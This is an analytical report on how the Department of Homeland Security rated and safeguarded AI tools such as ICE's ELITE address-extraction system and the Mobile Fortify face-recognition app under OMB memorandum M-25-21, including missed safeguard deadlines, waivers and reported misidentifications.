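The two passages are compatible if the test is what other evidence the officer relies on. Suppose a face search returns a man's name, and an officer detains him because of it. The search is a principal basis for the detention even though the officer made the decision. If the officer had already identified the man from his passport and ran the search as a formality, the search probably isn't a principal basis. A good justification would therefore describe the officer's other evidence and not just mention that an officer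 is involved.

Two other details favor a broader reading. OMB tells agencies to consider a tool's potential risks when they apply the definition, and it counts risks even where AI "merely informs" a decision. That passage defines risk, though, and a tool can carry some risk without being high-impact. The word "a" in "a principal basis" is stronger evidence, because a decision can have several principal bases. To arrest someone at home, for example, officers need a reason to arrest that person and an address to go to. Just Security argued in early 2025, when the previous memorandum used the same phrase, that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main one.

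### What changed from the Biden administration's rules

The phrase "a principal basis" comes from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden-era memorandum M-24-10. The second Trump administration kept the phrase but made it easier to decide that a tool is not high-impact.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
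| Presumption covers listed uses if the AI would | "control or significantly influence" the outcome | serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Who can rule a tool out | Chief AI Officer only | An "appropriate agency official" |
| What that person must prepare | Risk assessment specific to the system and its context | Written documentation |
| When OMB receives the decision | Within 30 days | On request, according to the main text |
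| Later review | Every year, and after significant changes in use | Optional |
| Public summary with a justification | Required | Required |

The change in later review could matter most for a tool like ELITE. If ICE first used ELITE to look up individual addresses and later to choose neighborhoods, M-24-10 would have required the Chief AI Officer to reconsider the rating. M-25-21 allows this but doesn't require it.

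The current definition is broader in one respect. Under M-24-10, AI was "rights-impacting" only if the decision concerned "a specific individual or entity". M-25-21 drops that condition, so a tool that sends officers to a neighborhood without naming anyone there fits the current definition more easily than the old one.

DHS already read the phrase narrowly under Biden. According to Just Security, the department at first presumed that all its immigration-related AI affected people's rights, then withdrew that rating from many tools. The December 2024 inventory identified 39 uses that affected rights or safety. DHS seemed to have decided that many other tools didn't affect rights because a person reviewed their output. These included ICE tools that translate and extract information from emails and phones. So the looser rules of 2025 can't fully explain DHS's ratings.

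At least one rating appears to have become stricter since then, rather than more lenient. In December 2024 DHS decided that a real-time translation tool ICE was developing did not affect people's rights, partly because ICE would not use it alone for vital materials. The January inventory rated ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services, apparently the same tool, high-impact.

### What ELITE does

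According to DHS's inventory entry, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) uses commercial language models to find addresses in warrants and criminal history records and put them into a standard format. These documents often give addresses in free text or in formats that are hard to search. ELITE also works with records from the Enforcement Integrated Database, an ICE system. Deportation officers review the resulting leads, decide which to pursue and share those with other offices to coordinate operations.

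Journalists have described ELITE as a much larger product. Drawing on internal ICE material, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 that the tool puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. Some addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. 404 Media later published a version of ELITE's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE, the Tool Palantir Made for ICE*. According to IBTimes UK, the manual describes ELITE as a "targeting tool" for "identifying and prioritising high-value targets", and Palantir has a $29.9 million contract to develop and maintain it.

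Both descriptions may be accurate. The inventory covers uses of AI, and M-25-21 applies only to the functions that use AI, not to the whole system around them. Ordinary software can produce a map and a dossier. The confidence score would not count as AI if it came from a fixed rule, such as giving newer addresses a higher score, but it would if it came from a model that learned from past cases. The entry has no information about the score, so a reader can't tell which method produces it.

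### The argument for DHS's rating

DHS decided that ELITE is not high-impact, saying that the AI's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers validate them before acting, and that enforcement decisions depend on a full investigation.

The best argument for this rating is that the language model has little to decide. If a warrant gives a man's address as "apt 4B, 1210 Elm, rear entrance", a clerk could type it into a database in a minute, and nobody would think the clerk had decided to arrest him. The model does the same job faster. An officer can check the result against the warrant, and the reason for the arrest comes from the man's record, not from the model.

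DHS can also distinguish ELITE from Hurricane Score, which it did rate high-impact. Hurricane Score predicted how a person would behave, and there was no original document to check the prediction against. An address extracted by ELITE is much easier to verify. If every tool that reformats text for an officer were high-impact, the agency would have to spend time on safeguards for document scanners and search boxes.

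### Where the argument fails

The claim that ELITE produces only addresses conflicts with DHS's own entry, which lists the tool's outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses". A lead is a suggestion about whom to pursue, and officers use these leads to coordinate operations.

Going to someone's door is also an action with serious effects, and the address determines whose door officers go to. Suppose a rap sheet contains the addresses of both a man and the woman he assaulted, and the model attaches hers to his name. An officer who opens the record will probably see the mistake, but one who checks only that the address exists may send a team to the woman's home before dawn, even if the investigation into the man was flawless.

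The problem is harder to contain when officers use the map to choose places. Suppose 40 old records give the address of the same homeless shelter. The map would show a cluster of 40 targets there, although most of those people may have left years ago. If officers go to the shelter and question whoever they find, they may stop people who aren't in the records at all. Checking each address against its source document would not reveal the problem, because the model could have copied all 40 correctly.

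ICE has used ELITE to decide where to go, according to sworn testimony in an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless immigration arrests. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the judge's opinion of 27 February 2026. One officer compared the app to Google Maps and said it showed people with an "immigration nexus". The term could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities, and the map could include people who had since become citizens. The judge highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

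The testimony shows that officers had reason to check the leads carefully. It does not give an error rate for the language model, because a lead can be wrong if the model misread a document, but also if the person moved or another agency supplied bad data.

ELITE's contribution to the arrests at the center of the case, in the town of Woodburn, is less certain. The Portland field office sent agents to an apartment complex based on "intelligence", which Biometric Update does not trace to the app. An officer called the site "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. Agents checked license plates in a database and followed a van whose registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving.

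In *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court barred immigration officers in Oregon from making warrantless arrests unless they first find probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. The court did not decide whether ELITE is high-impact. The government appealed in April 2026.

DHS's rating is reasonable if officers start with a named person and open the source document before they act, but much harder to justify if they use a map of unchecked addresses to decide where to go. The entry describes officers reviewing leads before they are shared, which supports the rating, but it doesn't mention the map or whether unreviewed leads appear on it. Since ICE has used the tool to choose places, DHS should either rate it high-impact or explain why that use doesn't depend on the extracted addresses.

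More details may come out in court. 404 Media reported in *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* that Just Futures Law is suing ICE for records on its Palantir tools.

### Does human review make a tool low-risk?

Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argued in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that DHS relies on a myth that people can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. By the time an officer sees a result, the system has already selected which sources to use, what to leave out and how to present the rest, and the officer can't forget what it showed.

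Froude's main example is CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defense company Anduril. The tower scans the border with cameras, identifies moving objects that are likely to be people and alerts agents. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Just Security made a similar objection to the tower's rating under the Biden rules.

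DHS rated Mobile Fortify and Hurricane Score high-impact, and Nextgov counted 35 high-impact entries in law enforcement alone. Froude therefore goes too far in claiming that DHS avoids the safeguards by declining to give its immigration enforcement tools that rating. But the ratings also weaken DHS's position, because agents review Mobile Fortify's matches and officers reviewed Hurricane Score's predictions. DHS evidently doesn't believe that human review is always enough to make a tool low-risk.

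Froude's point about selection is the more convincing half of the argument. Suppose 100 people cross a stretch of border in a night, and a tower detects 90 of them and also sends 60 alerts about cattle. An agent who looks at every image can dismiss the cattle, but looks at the 90 people only because the tower sent alerts about them. The agent never sees images of the ten people the tower missed, so even perfect review can't correct those errors.

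The same problem is larger in social media monitoring. Mackler reports that ICE plans to hire nearly 30 contractors to look for deportation leads and has bought access to a platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day. That would be over 250 million posts per contractor each day, so software will largely determine whose posts a human reviews.

The claim that people can't "unsee" an output is weaker. It applies equally to a paper file or a tip from a colleague, and being influenced by something doesn't make it a principal basis for a decision. Froude compares the effect to how misinformation can affect memory, and links to a meta-analysis of research on fake news. Reading a false news story is different from checking an address against a warrant, because the officer has the correct address on the page.

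Automation bias is a closer comparison. OMB defined it in M-24-10 as people's tendency to favor automated suggestions too heavily and to ignore or not look for contrary information. Agencies had to train staff to resist it. M-25-21 still requires training but no longer mentions automation bias. Just Security calls people's deference to automated output "well-documented" but doesn't describe a study.

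Even a well-established general tendency wouldn't show how often ICE officers accept wrong addresses. That depends on how much time they have, how easily they can open the original record and whether anyone penalizes them for slowing down. In the Oregon case, an agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which gives officers a reason to accept doubtful leads. The testimony that leads were generally inaccurate suggests that at least one officer didn't trust the tool blindly, but officers can distrust a tool and still follow its leads if they have no better ones.

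Mackler adds that reviewers may notice when a system recommends something harsher than they would have chosen, but miss an error that looks plausible, especially if they are in a hurry. With Hurricane Score, such an error could grow because the model used a person's existing level of monitoring as an input. Closer monitoring could raise the score, and the higher score could then justify closer monitoring. An officer who saw only the latest score might take it as new evidence.

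ICE could measure how well review works by adding some deliberately wrong addresses to the leads that officers check, counting how many the officers catch, and removing any they miss before anyone acts on them. The share of real leads that officers reject would not be enough to measure this, because a rejection rate of 2% could mean that the leads are excellent or that hardly anyone is checking.

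Until DHS publishes something like this, "an officer reviews the output" describes the procedure without showing that it prevents harm. Review can still justify a lower rating when officers have independent evidence and time to use it, but not when the tool determines what they see.

### Tools that changed class in mid-2026

FedScoop reported that in the revised inventory DHS lowered the rating of "a few" tools and raised one. It named two that moved down.

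| Tool | User | Change | Reason in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | CBP | Down from high-impact | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database | U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services | Down from high-impact | Not a principal basis; works as an advanced search function |
| Answer Engine | Transportation Security Administration | Up to high-impact | None |

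The change to CBP's traveler tool is the hardest to defend. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it possibly "the most troubling entry in the set" because CBP also erased its answers about the tool's safeguards. CBP may have had a good reason for the new rating, since the tool's name suggests that travelers use it to confirm their own identity, and CBP may have concluded that officers decide whom to admit on other grounds. But M-25-21 requires an agency to publish a justification when it decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The downgrade broke that rule unless DHS published a justification elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold it.

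DHS did explain why it downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It described the tool as a search function, which makes sense if an officer types in a name and gets a file. However, the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud. A face match could suggest that an applicant has used two identities, and an officer might refuse the application largely for that reason. The explanation would be more convincing if DHS described what officers must do to confirm a match.

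Bowman said that any downgrade needs at least a written justification. A justification is less urgent for an upgrade, which adds to the agency's obligations instead of reducing them, but it would still help readers judge similar tools. DHS gave no reason for raising the rating of Answer Engine, a screening tool, but did describe its safeguards. Bowman thought the change made the inventory more honest. He also warned that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or kept from traveling, which is probably the best argument for the new rating.

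## Checking the safeguards against the April 2026 deadline

When DHS published the January inventory, ICE had been using Mobile Fortify for eight months and, by its own account, had not finished any of the safeguards that OMB requires for high-impact AI. M-25-21 lists these seven safeguards as minimum risk management practices. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that each high-impact tool met them, and had to "safely discontinue" the AI functions of any tool that did not. DHS updated its inventory more than two months after the deadline, and there is no sign that it stopped using the app between the deadline and the update.

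### The seven practices and how to check them

The inventory asks nine questions about the seven practices, three of them about the AI impact assessment. Officials answer most of the questions by choosing from preset options, so readers need other documents to check whether a practice is actually in place.

Before deploying a high-impact tool, agencies must test it in a way that reflects real-world use and plan how to reduce the risks. ICE must do this even though CBP runs Mobile Fortify's matching software. OMB tells agencies that lack access to a model to test it from the outside, for example by sending it queries and checking the results. The best evidence would be a test report dated before 20 May 2025, when the app went live, with error rates for phone photos taken outdoors.

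The AI impact assessment is the agency's written case for using the tool. It must cover the tool's purpose and expected benefits, the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and when the agency will reassess the tool. Someone at the agency who wasn't involved in developing the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. That signature would be better evidence than any answer in the inventory because it shows who took responsibility and should be dated. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish these assessments, so outsiders may need to file a public records request to see one.

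The assessment should also draw on any relevant privacy impact assessment. In a coalition letter, EPIC (2025) pointed out that ICE had not written one specifically for Mobile Fortify. The department's privacy analysis concluded that the app required one, but CBP and ICE privacy officers decided that existing documents were enough. One of those documents, on the Enforcement Integrated Database, may explain how ICE handles records but is unlikely to cover the risks of photographing strangers on the street.

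After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool by continuing to test it and having people review it periodically, looking for problems with performance, security, privacy or civil rights. It must also watch for changes in the software or in how staff use it. If CBP installed a new NEC algorithm, or ICE gave the app to a new group of agents, the original tests might no longer apply. Evidence of monitoring would be a series of dated reviews, not just a plan, with results such as how many matches turned out to be wrong and what ICE did about them.

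Operators need training on the particular tool, an assessment of whether they can use it properly, and continued oversight. A general course on AI wouldn't meet the training requirement. Agents with Mobile Fortify should know what to do when the app returns two possible matches, or one that doesn't look like the person in front of them. ICE could show this with its training material and the share of users who passed a test before getting access.

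M-25-21 also requires human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm. One fail-safe for a face search would be a rule requiring agents to confirm a match with fingerprints or documents before they detain anyone. To show that this rule works, ICE would need records of agents letting people go because a second check contradicted the app. Another fail-safe would be software that blocks further scans after several failed attempts.

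People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can adapt an existing appeals process to meet this requirement. Immigration court might count for someone ICE tries to deport, but it offers little to a citizen whom agents detain for an hour because of a false match and then release. That person may not know that agents used the app. Evidence of a working process would include public instructions, the number of complaints and how long ICE took to answer them.

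The words "when appropriate" give agencies broad discretion. According to FedScoop, DHS answered that an appeals process did not apply to Answer Engine, the airport screening tool it upgraded to high-impact. Bowman called that inconsistent because the tool could keep someone from traveling.

The last practice, feedback, requires agencies to give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and to take the comments into account. OMB suggests usability tests, public hearings and requests for comment, among other methods. An email address might count as a way to comment, but ICE could show that it took comments into account only by naming something it changed as a result.

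### ICE's answers for Mobile Fortify

In its January entry, ICE described testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe, appeals, feedback and training as "in-progress". The answer on training referred to "monitoring protocols", apparently because someone had copied it from the previous question. ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment, but it had already given agents the face-scanning app.

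The revised inventory still lists Mobile Fortify as deployed and high-impact. FedScoop found that DHS had "generally filled in" the safeguard answers for its high-impact tools. In January, ICE said it was still developing monitoring protocols for the app. It now says it has established "sufficient" ones, according to EconoTimes. Readers can compare the other eight answers in ICE's entry, DHS-2577, in both versions of the spreadsheet.

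CBP's entry for Mobile Fortify needs a separate check. Both entries list the app as high-impact, and FedScoop reported in January that several of the practices were still incomplete. CBP runs the matching software and can test it directly, so its answer on testing matters more than ICE's for judging the models' accuracy. But CBP's tests wouldn't show whether ICE had trained its own agents or given the people they scan a way to complain.

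In January DHS gave the same "in-progress" answers on testing, the impact assessment and independent review for CBP's social media search tool as it did for Mobile Fortify. The CBP tool had been in use for a year and also lacked formal security approval.

A change from "in-progress" to "yes" means DHS now officially claims to have the safeguard, so auditors can ask for the documents behind the claim. But the form has no field for when the agency completed a safeguard, so ICE might have finished its monitoring protocols in March or the day before DHS updated the file. The answer also doesn't show what the protocols require or whether anyone follows them. ICE could truthfully answer "yes" even if monitoring had already found serious problems.

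An agency has little reason to make itself look worse than it is, so an answer of "no" or "in-progress" is usually more credible than a "yes". In April, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. A NASA spokesperson told them that the agency's one high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but NASA's updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as incomplete.

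### Did DHS break the rules?

ICE's January answers are good evidence that it deployed Mobile Fortify too early. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", and the app went live 47 days after OMB issued the memorandum.

DHS could reply that it had a full year to put all seven practices in place, including this one. That makes sense for tools already running in April 2025, since it was too late to assess them before deployment. It is less convincing for new tools, because an agency could deploy one first and assess it up to a year later. M-25-21 doesn't directly address how the one-year deadline applies to new tools, but the words "before deploying" are hard to read as allowing a later assessment.

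DHS had posted no update to its inventory when FedScoop checked in April, and it did not respond to questions. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services hadn't posted updates either. The missing updates don't prove that the safeguards were late, because the deadline was for documenting them. OMB also required agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance, but set no exact date for doing so. ICE might have had a signed impact assessment on file by 3 April.

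But DHS kept using the app, which FedScoop described in April as currently deployed. DHS should have stopped unless it had completed all seven practices by the deadline or waived the missing ones. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop in July that there should be "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July with tools that previously had no safeguard information. DHS again did not respond to FedScoop before the article was published.

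By the time of FedScoop's April check, a partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, which may well have delayed some assessments. Darrell West of Brookings rejected the shutdown as an excuse because people knew the deadline was coming. M-25-21 also required DHS to stop using any AI whose assessment was late, and stopping takes much less staff time than doing the assessment.

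The department also had experience with such safeguards. Anex-Ries noted that agencies had been working on similar ones since March 2024. DHS (2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed tools affecting rights or safety met the safeguards required by the Biden administration's rules in December 2024, and OMB approved short extensions for others. M-25-21, however, has no procedure for extensions.

Some agencies updated their inventories soon after the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine safeguard answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses, more than DHS has. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet federal standards.

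### The pilot exemption and ICE's license plate tool

An agency can run a pilot of a high-impact tool without meeting all seven practices. M-25-21 sets four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
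- The agency applies the seven practices where practicable.

License Plate Capture and Analysis helps ICE investigators find vehicle movements and patterns that they might otherwise miss. In January, ICE listed the tool as deployed, with a start date of September 2025. Its independent review and impact assessment were unfinished, and it did not yet have an appropriate fail-safe, MeriTalk reported. In the revised inventory, ICE changed the tool's stage to pilot and deleted the safeguard answers without explaining why.

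The January label may have been a mistake. The inventory uses the same date field for the start of a pilot and the start of operational use, so September 2025 could be either. Or ICE may have cut back a tool that it had been using widely. It may also have been unable to finish the safeguards and changed the label to avoid switching the tool off. The entry doesn't contain enough information to show which explanation is right.

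Even if the new label is accurate, the tool is a doubtful fit for the exemption, which covers pilots of "a proposed AI use case". ICE had already listed the tool as deployed and, by July 2026, had been using it for about ten months, a long time for a pilot of limited duration. Drivers can hardly opt out of license plate tracking they don't know about, though OMB requires an opt-out only "when possible". DHS could resolve most of these doubts by publishing the Chief AI Officer's certification, the number of users and a planned end date.

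### Has DHS waived any safeguards?

The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a deployed tool. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that specific tool in its setting, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it.

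Some practices would be easier to waive than others. DHS might argue that explaining an appeals process to everyone agents scan would disrupt street operations, but it would have a much harder time arguing that measuring how often the app is wrong would make people less safe.

It is unclear whether DHS has waived any safeguards. Agencies had to publish a summary and justification of each waiver on their AI web pages by 3 April. FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories didn't mention waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. It waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had rated the tool not high-impact and so shouldn't have needed a waiver.

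The Energy entry is still a useful guide because its answer on independent review begins "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice" (CAIO means Chief AI Officer). Anyone checking DHS can search the safeguard columns for similar wording. The lack of any mention of waivers on the department's web page doesn't prove that none exist, since OMB also tells agencies to state publicly when they have none to report.

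Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that DHS has since given its Chief AI Officer a broader power, to waive any requirement in a revised department directive that took effect in September 2026. The requirements include the department's own ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman, who told Wilkinson that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule, objected that the department's privacy and civil rights staff don't have to review a waiver, that DHS doesn't have to tell Congress or the public about it, and that it never expires.

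This waiver power probably doesn't extend to OMB's seven practices. Under the directive, waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which includes M-25-21, so OMB's conditions should still apply. Levinson-Waldman, who directs the Brennan Center's Liberty and National Security program, expects any competent Chief AI Officer could explain away a conflict with other policies. That is a serious concern for the department's own bans but a smaller one for the seven practices, because OMB has to receive a report and the public is supposed to get a summary.

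ICE told Wilkinson that its AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that it would assess whether any AI in a new $125 million contract is consistent with the directive. The contract is for services that could monitor a million people. However, if the officer can waive the directive's bans, consistency with the directive provides less assurance than it seems to.

### The translation service and other changes of stage

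ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services, which it developed with Microsoft Azure, moved the other way, from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025. Even if only a pilot began then, the January inventory was wrong to label the service pre-deployment.

M-25-21 presumes translation to be high-impact if it directly informs an agency's decision, and ICE uses this service in immigration interviews. Suppose a woman says that she left her village after an attack, but the service translates "after" as "before". The officer may decide that she couldn't have witnessed the attack and is lying, and if she doesn't speak English, she can't notice the error.

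Bowman praised the new entry for disclosing the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them, but said that ICE, "intentionally or not", had hidden the tool from the public. A late disclosure can't show whether the safeguards were in place from the start. It matters a great deal to someone who had an interview in the autumn of 2025 whether ICE tested the service before June 2025 or a year later.

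| Tool | Change in the revised inventory | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed to pilot | September 2025 |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment to deployed | June 2025 |
| FLIR 280 HD (Coast Guard) | Pilot to retired | September 2024 |
| Source code tool (CBP) | Pre-deployment to retired | None given |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | February 2019 |
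| Résumé screener (ICE) | Retired | January 2026 |
| AskTSA (Transportation Security Administration) | Deleted | December 2024 |

Three of the four retired tools, all except CBP's source code tool, were high-impact. Retiring a tool is a legitimate way to meet the deadline, since M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its requirements. But the inventory has no field for the retirement date, so readers can't tell whether ICE and the Coast Guard stopped using these tools by 3 April.

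Other agencies besides DHS have changed labels around the deadline. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, and Energy downgraded two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Such changes may be proper, but each removes a tool from the safeguards, so the agency should explain it.

Bowman credited DHS with revisiting its inventory instead of letting it "gather dust for a year", but called the revisions "puzzling and uneven". Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the mid-year update, because the public shouldn't have to wait a year to hear about important changes. Both have a point, since without the revision the public would not have learned from the inventory that the translation service was already in use.

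### Who can enforce the deadline

According to one of its footnotes, M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone Mobile Fortify misidentifies probably can't sue just because ICE skipped a test. That person could still sue under the Constitution or another law, and an unfinished impact assessment might be useful evidence.

Within DHS, the Chief AI Officer oversees compliance but is also supposed to promote AI use. One argument for combining these jobs is that an official who helps offices adopt AI is likely to hear about new tools early. But promoting AI also gives the officer a reason to keep tools running, and the officer can waive the safeguards.

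OMB has the most direct authority over DHS. It can request the department's documentation and conduct "periodic accountability reviews", though M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline. As of December 2026, OMB does not appear to have announced any action against DHS over the safeguards, but it may have pressed the department privately.

GAO can audit DHS and make recommendations, but it can't order the department to switch off a tool. In 2023 GAO recommended that DHS plan how to bring each AI application into line with the 2020 executive order, or retire those that didn't comply. DHS agreed, and in June 2024 it expected to finish revising its policies by the end of January 2025. GAO's February 2026 finding came before the April safeguards deadline, so it can't show whether DHS met it.

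In March 2026, GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address the privacy risks of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. An agency could therefore meet all of OMB's requirements and still leave some privacy risks unaddressed.

An inspector general can examine the documents behind an agency's answers. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the inspector general for tax administration found inconsistencies in how the Internal Revenue Service tracked data quality checks for its high-impact AI. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September, its inspector general called for better classifications, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). A similar audit at DHS could compare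 the date on Mobile Fortify's impact assessment with the date the app went live.

In January, Senators Warner and Kaine sent the DHS inspector general a broader request, to investigate technology purchases that might violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. The inspector general could complete that investigation without checking any of the seven practices. Congress could demand the impact assessment, or write the practices into law so that a new OMB memorandum couldn't remove them.

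## How Mobile Fortify has been used in the field

In its inventory entry, ICE describes Mobile Fortify as a tool for "confirming individuals' identities". Court filings and news reports describe agents scanning people they had already handcuffed, US citizens who had no ID on them, and a 16-year-old riding a bike.

The inventory has no field for how often agents use a tool, so the public count comes from a lawsuit. The State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges, without giving a source, that DHS had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times by 12 January 2026. In February, WIRED reported 100,000 uses, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, but that may be the same figure.

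If the count starts on 20 May 2025, when ICE says it began using the app, 100,000 scans is about 420 a day. The total is a count of scans rather than people, and agents sometimes scan the same person twice. It is also nearly 11 months old.

### Whom agents scan and whether people can refuse

DHS's privacy analysis allows agents to use the app when they encounter "an individual or associates of that individual", whatever their citizenship. An associate could be a coworker standing next to the person ICE came for. DHS says the policy covers citizens because agents don't know whether someone is a citizen when they first meet them. That is a fair reason not to ban scans of citizens, since agents could hardly follow such a ban, but it doesn't explain why agents need no particular suspicion to scan someone.

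In their lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago describe three encounters with people who said they were citizens. In one, agents stopped Jesus Gutierrez as he walked home from a gym in Chicago, put him in an SUV and handcuffed him. They then scanned his face with Mobile Fortify and acknowledged that he was a citizen, as he had told them. The plaintiffs make this allegation "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but don't claim to know it first-hand.

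In October 2025, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers on bikes near a high school in Aurora, Illinois. One said he was 16 and a citizen, but didn't have his school ID with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* covers footage from Aurora, apparently of the same stop. Later that month, agents pulled over a man on his way to work and asked him to take off his hat so they could "run" his information. The plaintiffs don't say what either scan returned, or say for certain that the agents were using Mobile Fortify.

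Agents have also used the app on protesters. Bloomberg Government reported that DHS personnel pulled images from the databases while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. The evidence that agents have used it on people who only watch or film them is less direct. NPR interviewed people whom agents had approached by name, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, but agents can also get names from license plates. Observers in Maine who sued DHS in February 2026 allege that agents used both facial recognition and license plates, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*.

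ICE doesn't give people a chance to decline a Mobile Fortify scan. Citizens can refuse a face scan when they enter or leave the country, Biometric Update noted, and those scans use largely the same technology. Someone on the street might be able to turn away from the phone, but a person in handcuffs is unlikely to avoid it.

### Documented errors

The best-documented misidentification happened in Oregon around October 2025. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different names for the same detained woman, both wrong.

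The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*, a secondhand account of the testimony, has more detail. An agent repositioned the handcuffed woman's head between the two photos. The first scan gave a "maybe" match to someone named Maria, and the second a "possible" match to someone else. The agent testified that he "didn't know" which was right. Agents detained the woman anyway because she spoke Spanish, was with people they suspected were noncitizens, and had a "possible match".

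The agents counted a match as a reason to detain her, even though the two conflicting results should have made them trust both less. Requiring agents to release someone, or at least to disregard the app, when two scans disagree would address this.

The error became public because of a lawsuit. 404 Media obtained the testimony and published it in January 2026, about three months after the raid and shortly before DHS released the inventory. Most people whom agents stop never get to question them under oath, so the small number of known errors is not evidence that errors are rare.

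It is also unclear which inventory entry covers this scan. 404 Media's witness worked for CBP, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* attributes the scan to ICE officers. Either account could be right if the agencies were working together. Anyone looking for the safeguards that applied to the woman would have to read both entries.

Footage from an Oregon raid, probably the same one, shows an agent holding a phone up to a farm worker's face after agents restrained him. An agent later says, "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him," according to Truthout's *Newly released footage highlights ICE’s use of facial recognition technology*. The government may have had no photo of the man, so the result isn't necessarily an error. A judge ruled in February that the arrests were unlawful.

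Some critics also cite the case of a US citizen in Florida whom officials wrongly judged deportable after a biometric check. This happened in April 2025, a month before ICE began using the app, so it probably involved another system.

| Person scanned | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in Oregon | Two wrong names | Sworn testimony, reported by the press |
| Farm worker in Oregon | No match | Video footage |
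| Jesus Gutierrez, Chicago | Confirmed as a citizen | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| Teenager in Aurora | Unknown | Allegation in a lawsuit; video |
| Driver in Illinois | Unknown | Allegation in a lawsuit |

The testimony is the strongest evidence in the table because the witness was under oath and had no obvious reason to make the app look worse than it was. No judge or jury has tested the Illinois allegations.

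In the first three cases, agents restrained the person before the scan. The app could affect whom they released, but it didn't determine whom they stopped. It apparently helped Gutierrez, but it might not help a citizen who has no passport or other photo in the databases, because a scan that finds no match can't confirm citizenship.

### Is a match "definitive"?

404 Media reported that ICE told lawmakers the app provides a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. This is a news account of ICE's statements, not a published policy, so the exact wording may have included conditions.

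If ICE does treat matches this way, it is making a mistake, because the face may belong to someone else, and even a correct match may lead to a record that is out of date.

ICE has a point about birth certificates. They usually have no photo, so carrying one doesn't prove that it belongs to the carrier. A face match links a person's face to a record, which the certificate can't do, but that is a reason to check both. If the certificate and the app's result conflict, the officer needs a third piece of evidence, such as fingerprints, to find out which is wrong.

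ICE's own inventory entry describes the results as "possible matches", which is hard to reconcile with the claim. The agent in Oregon evidently didn't think they were definitive either. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by The Biggish, said that manufacturers and police departments with policies on the technology agree that it can't make a positive identification. CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a face match at the border.

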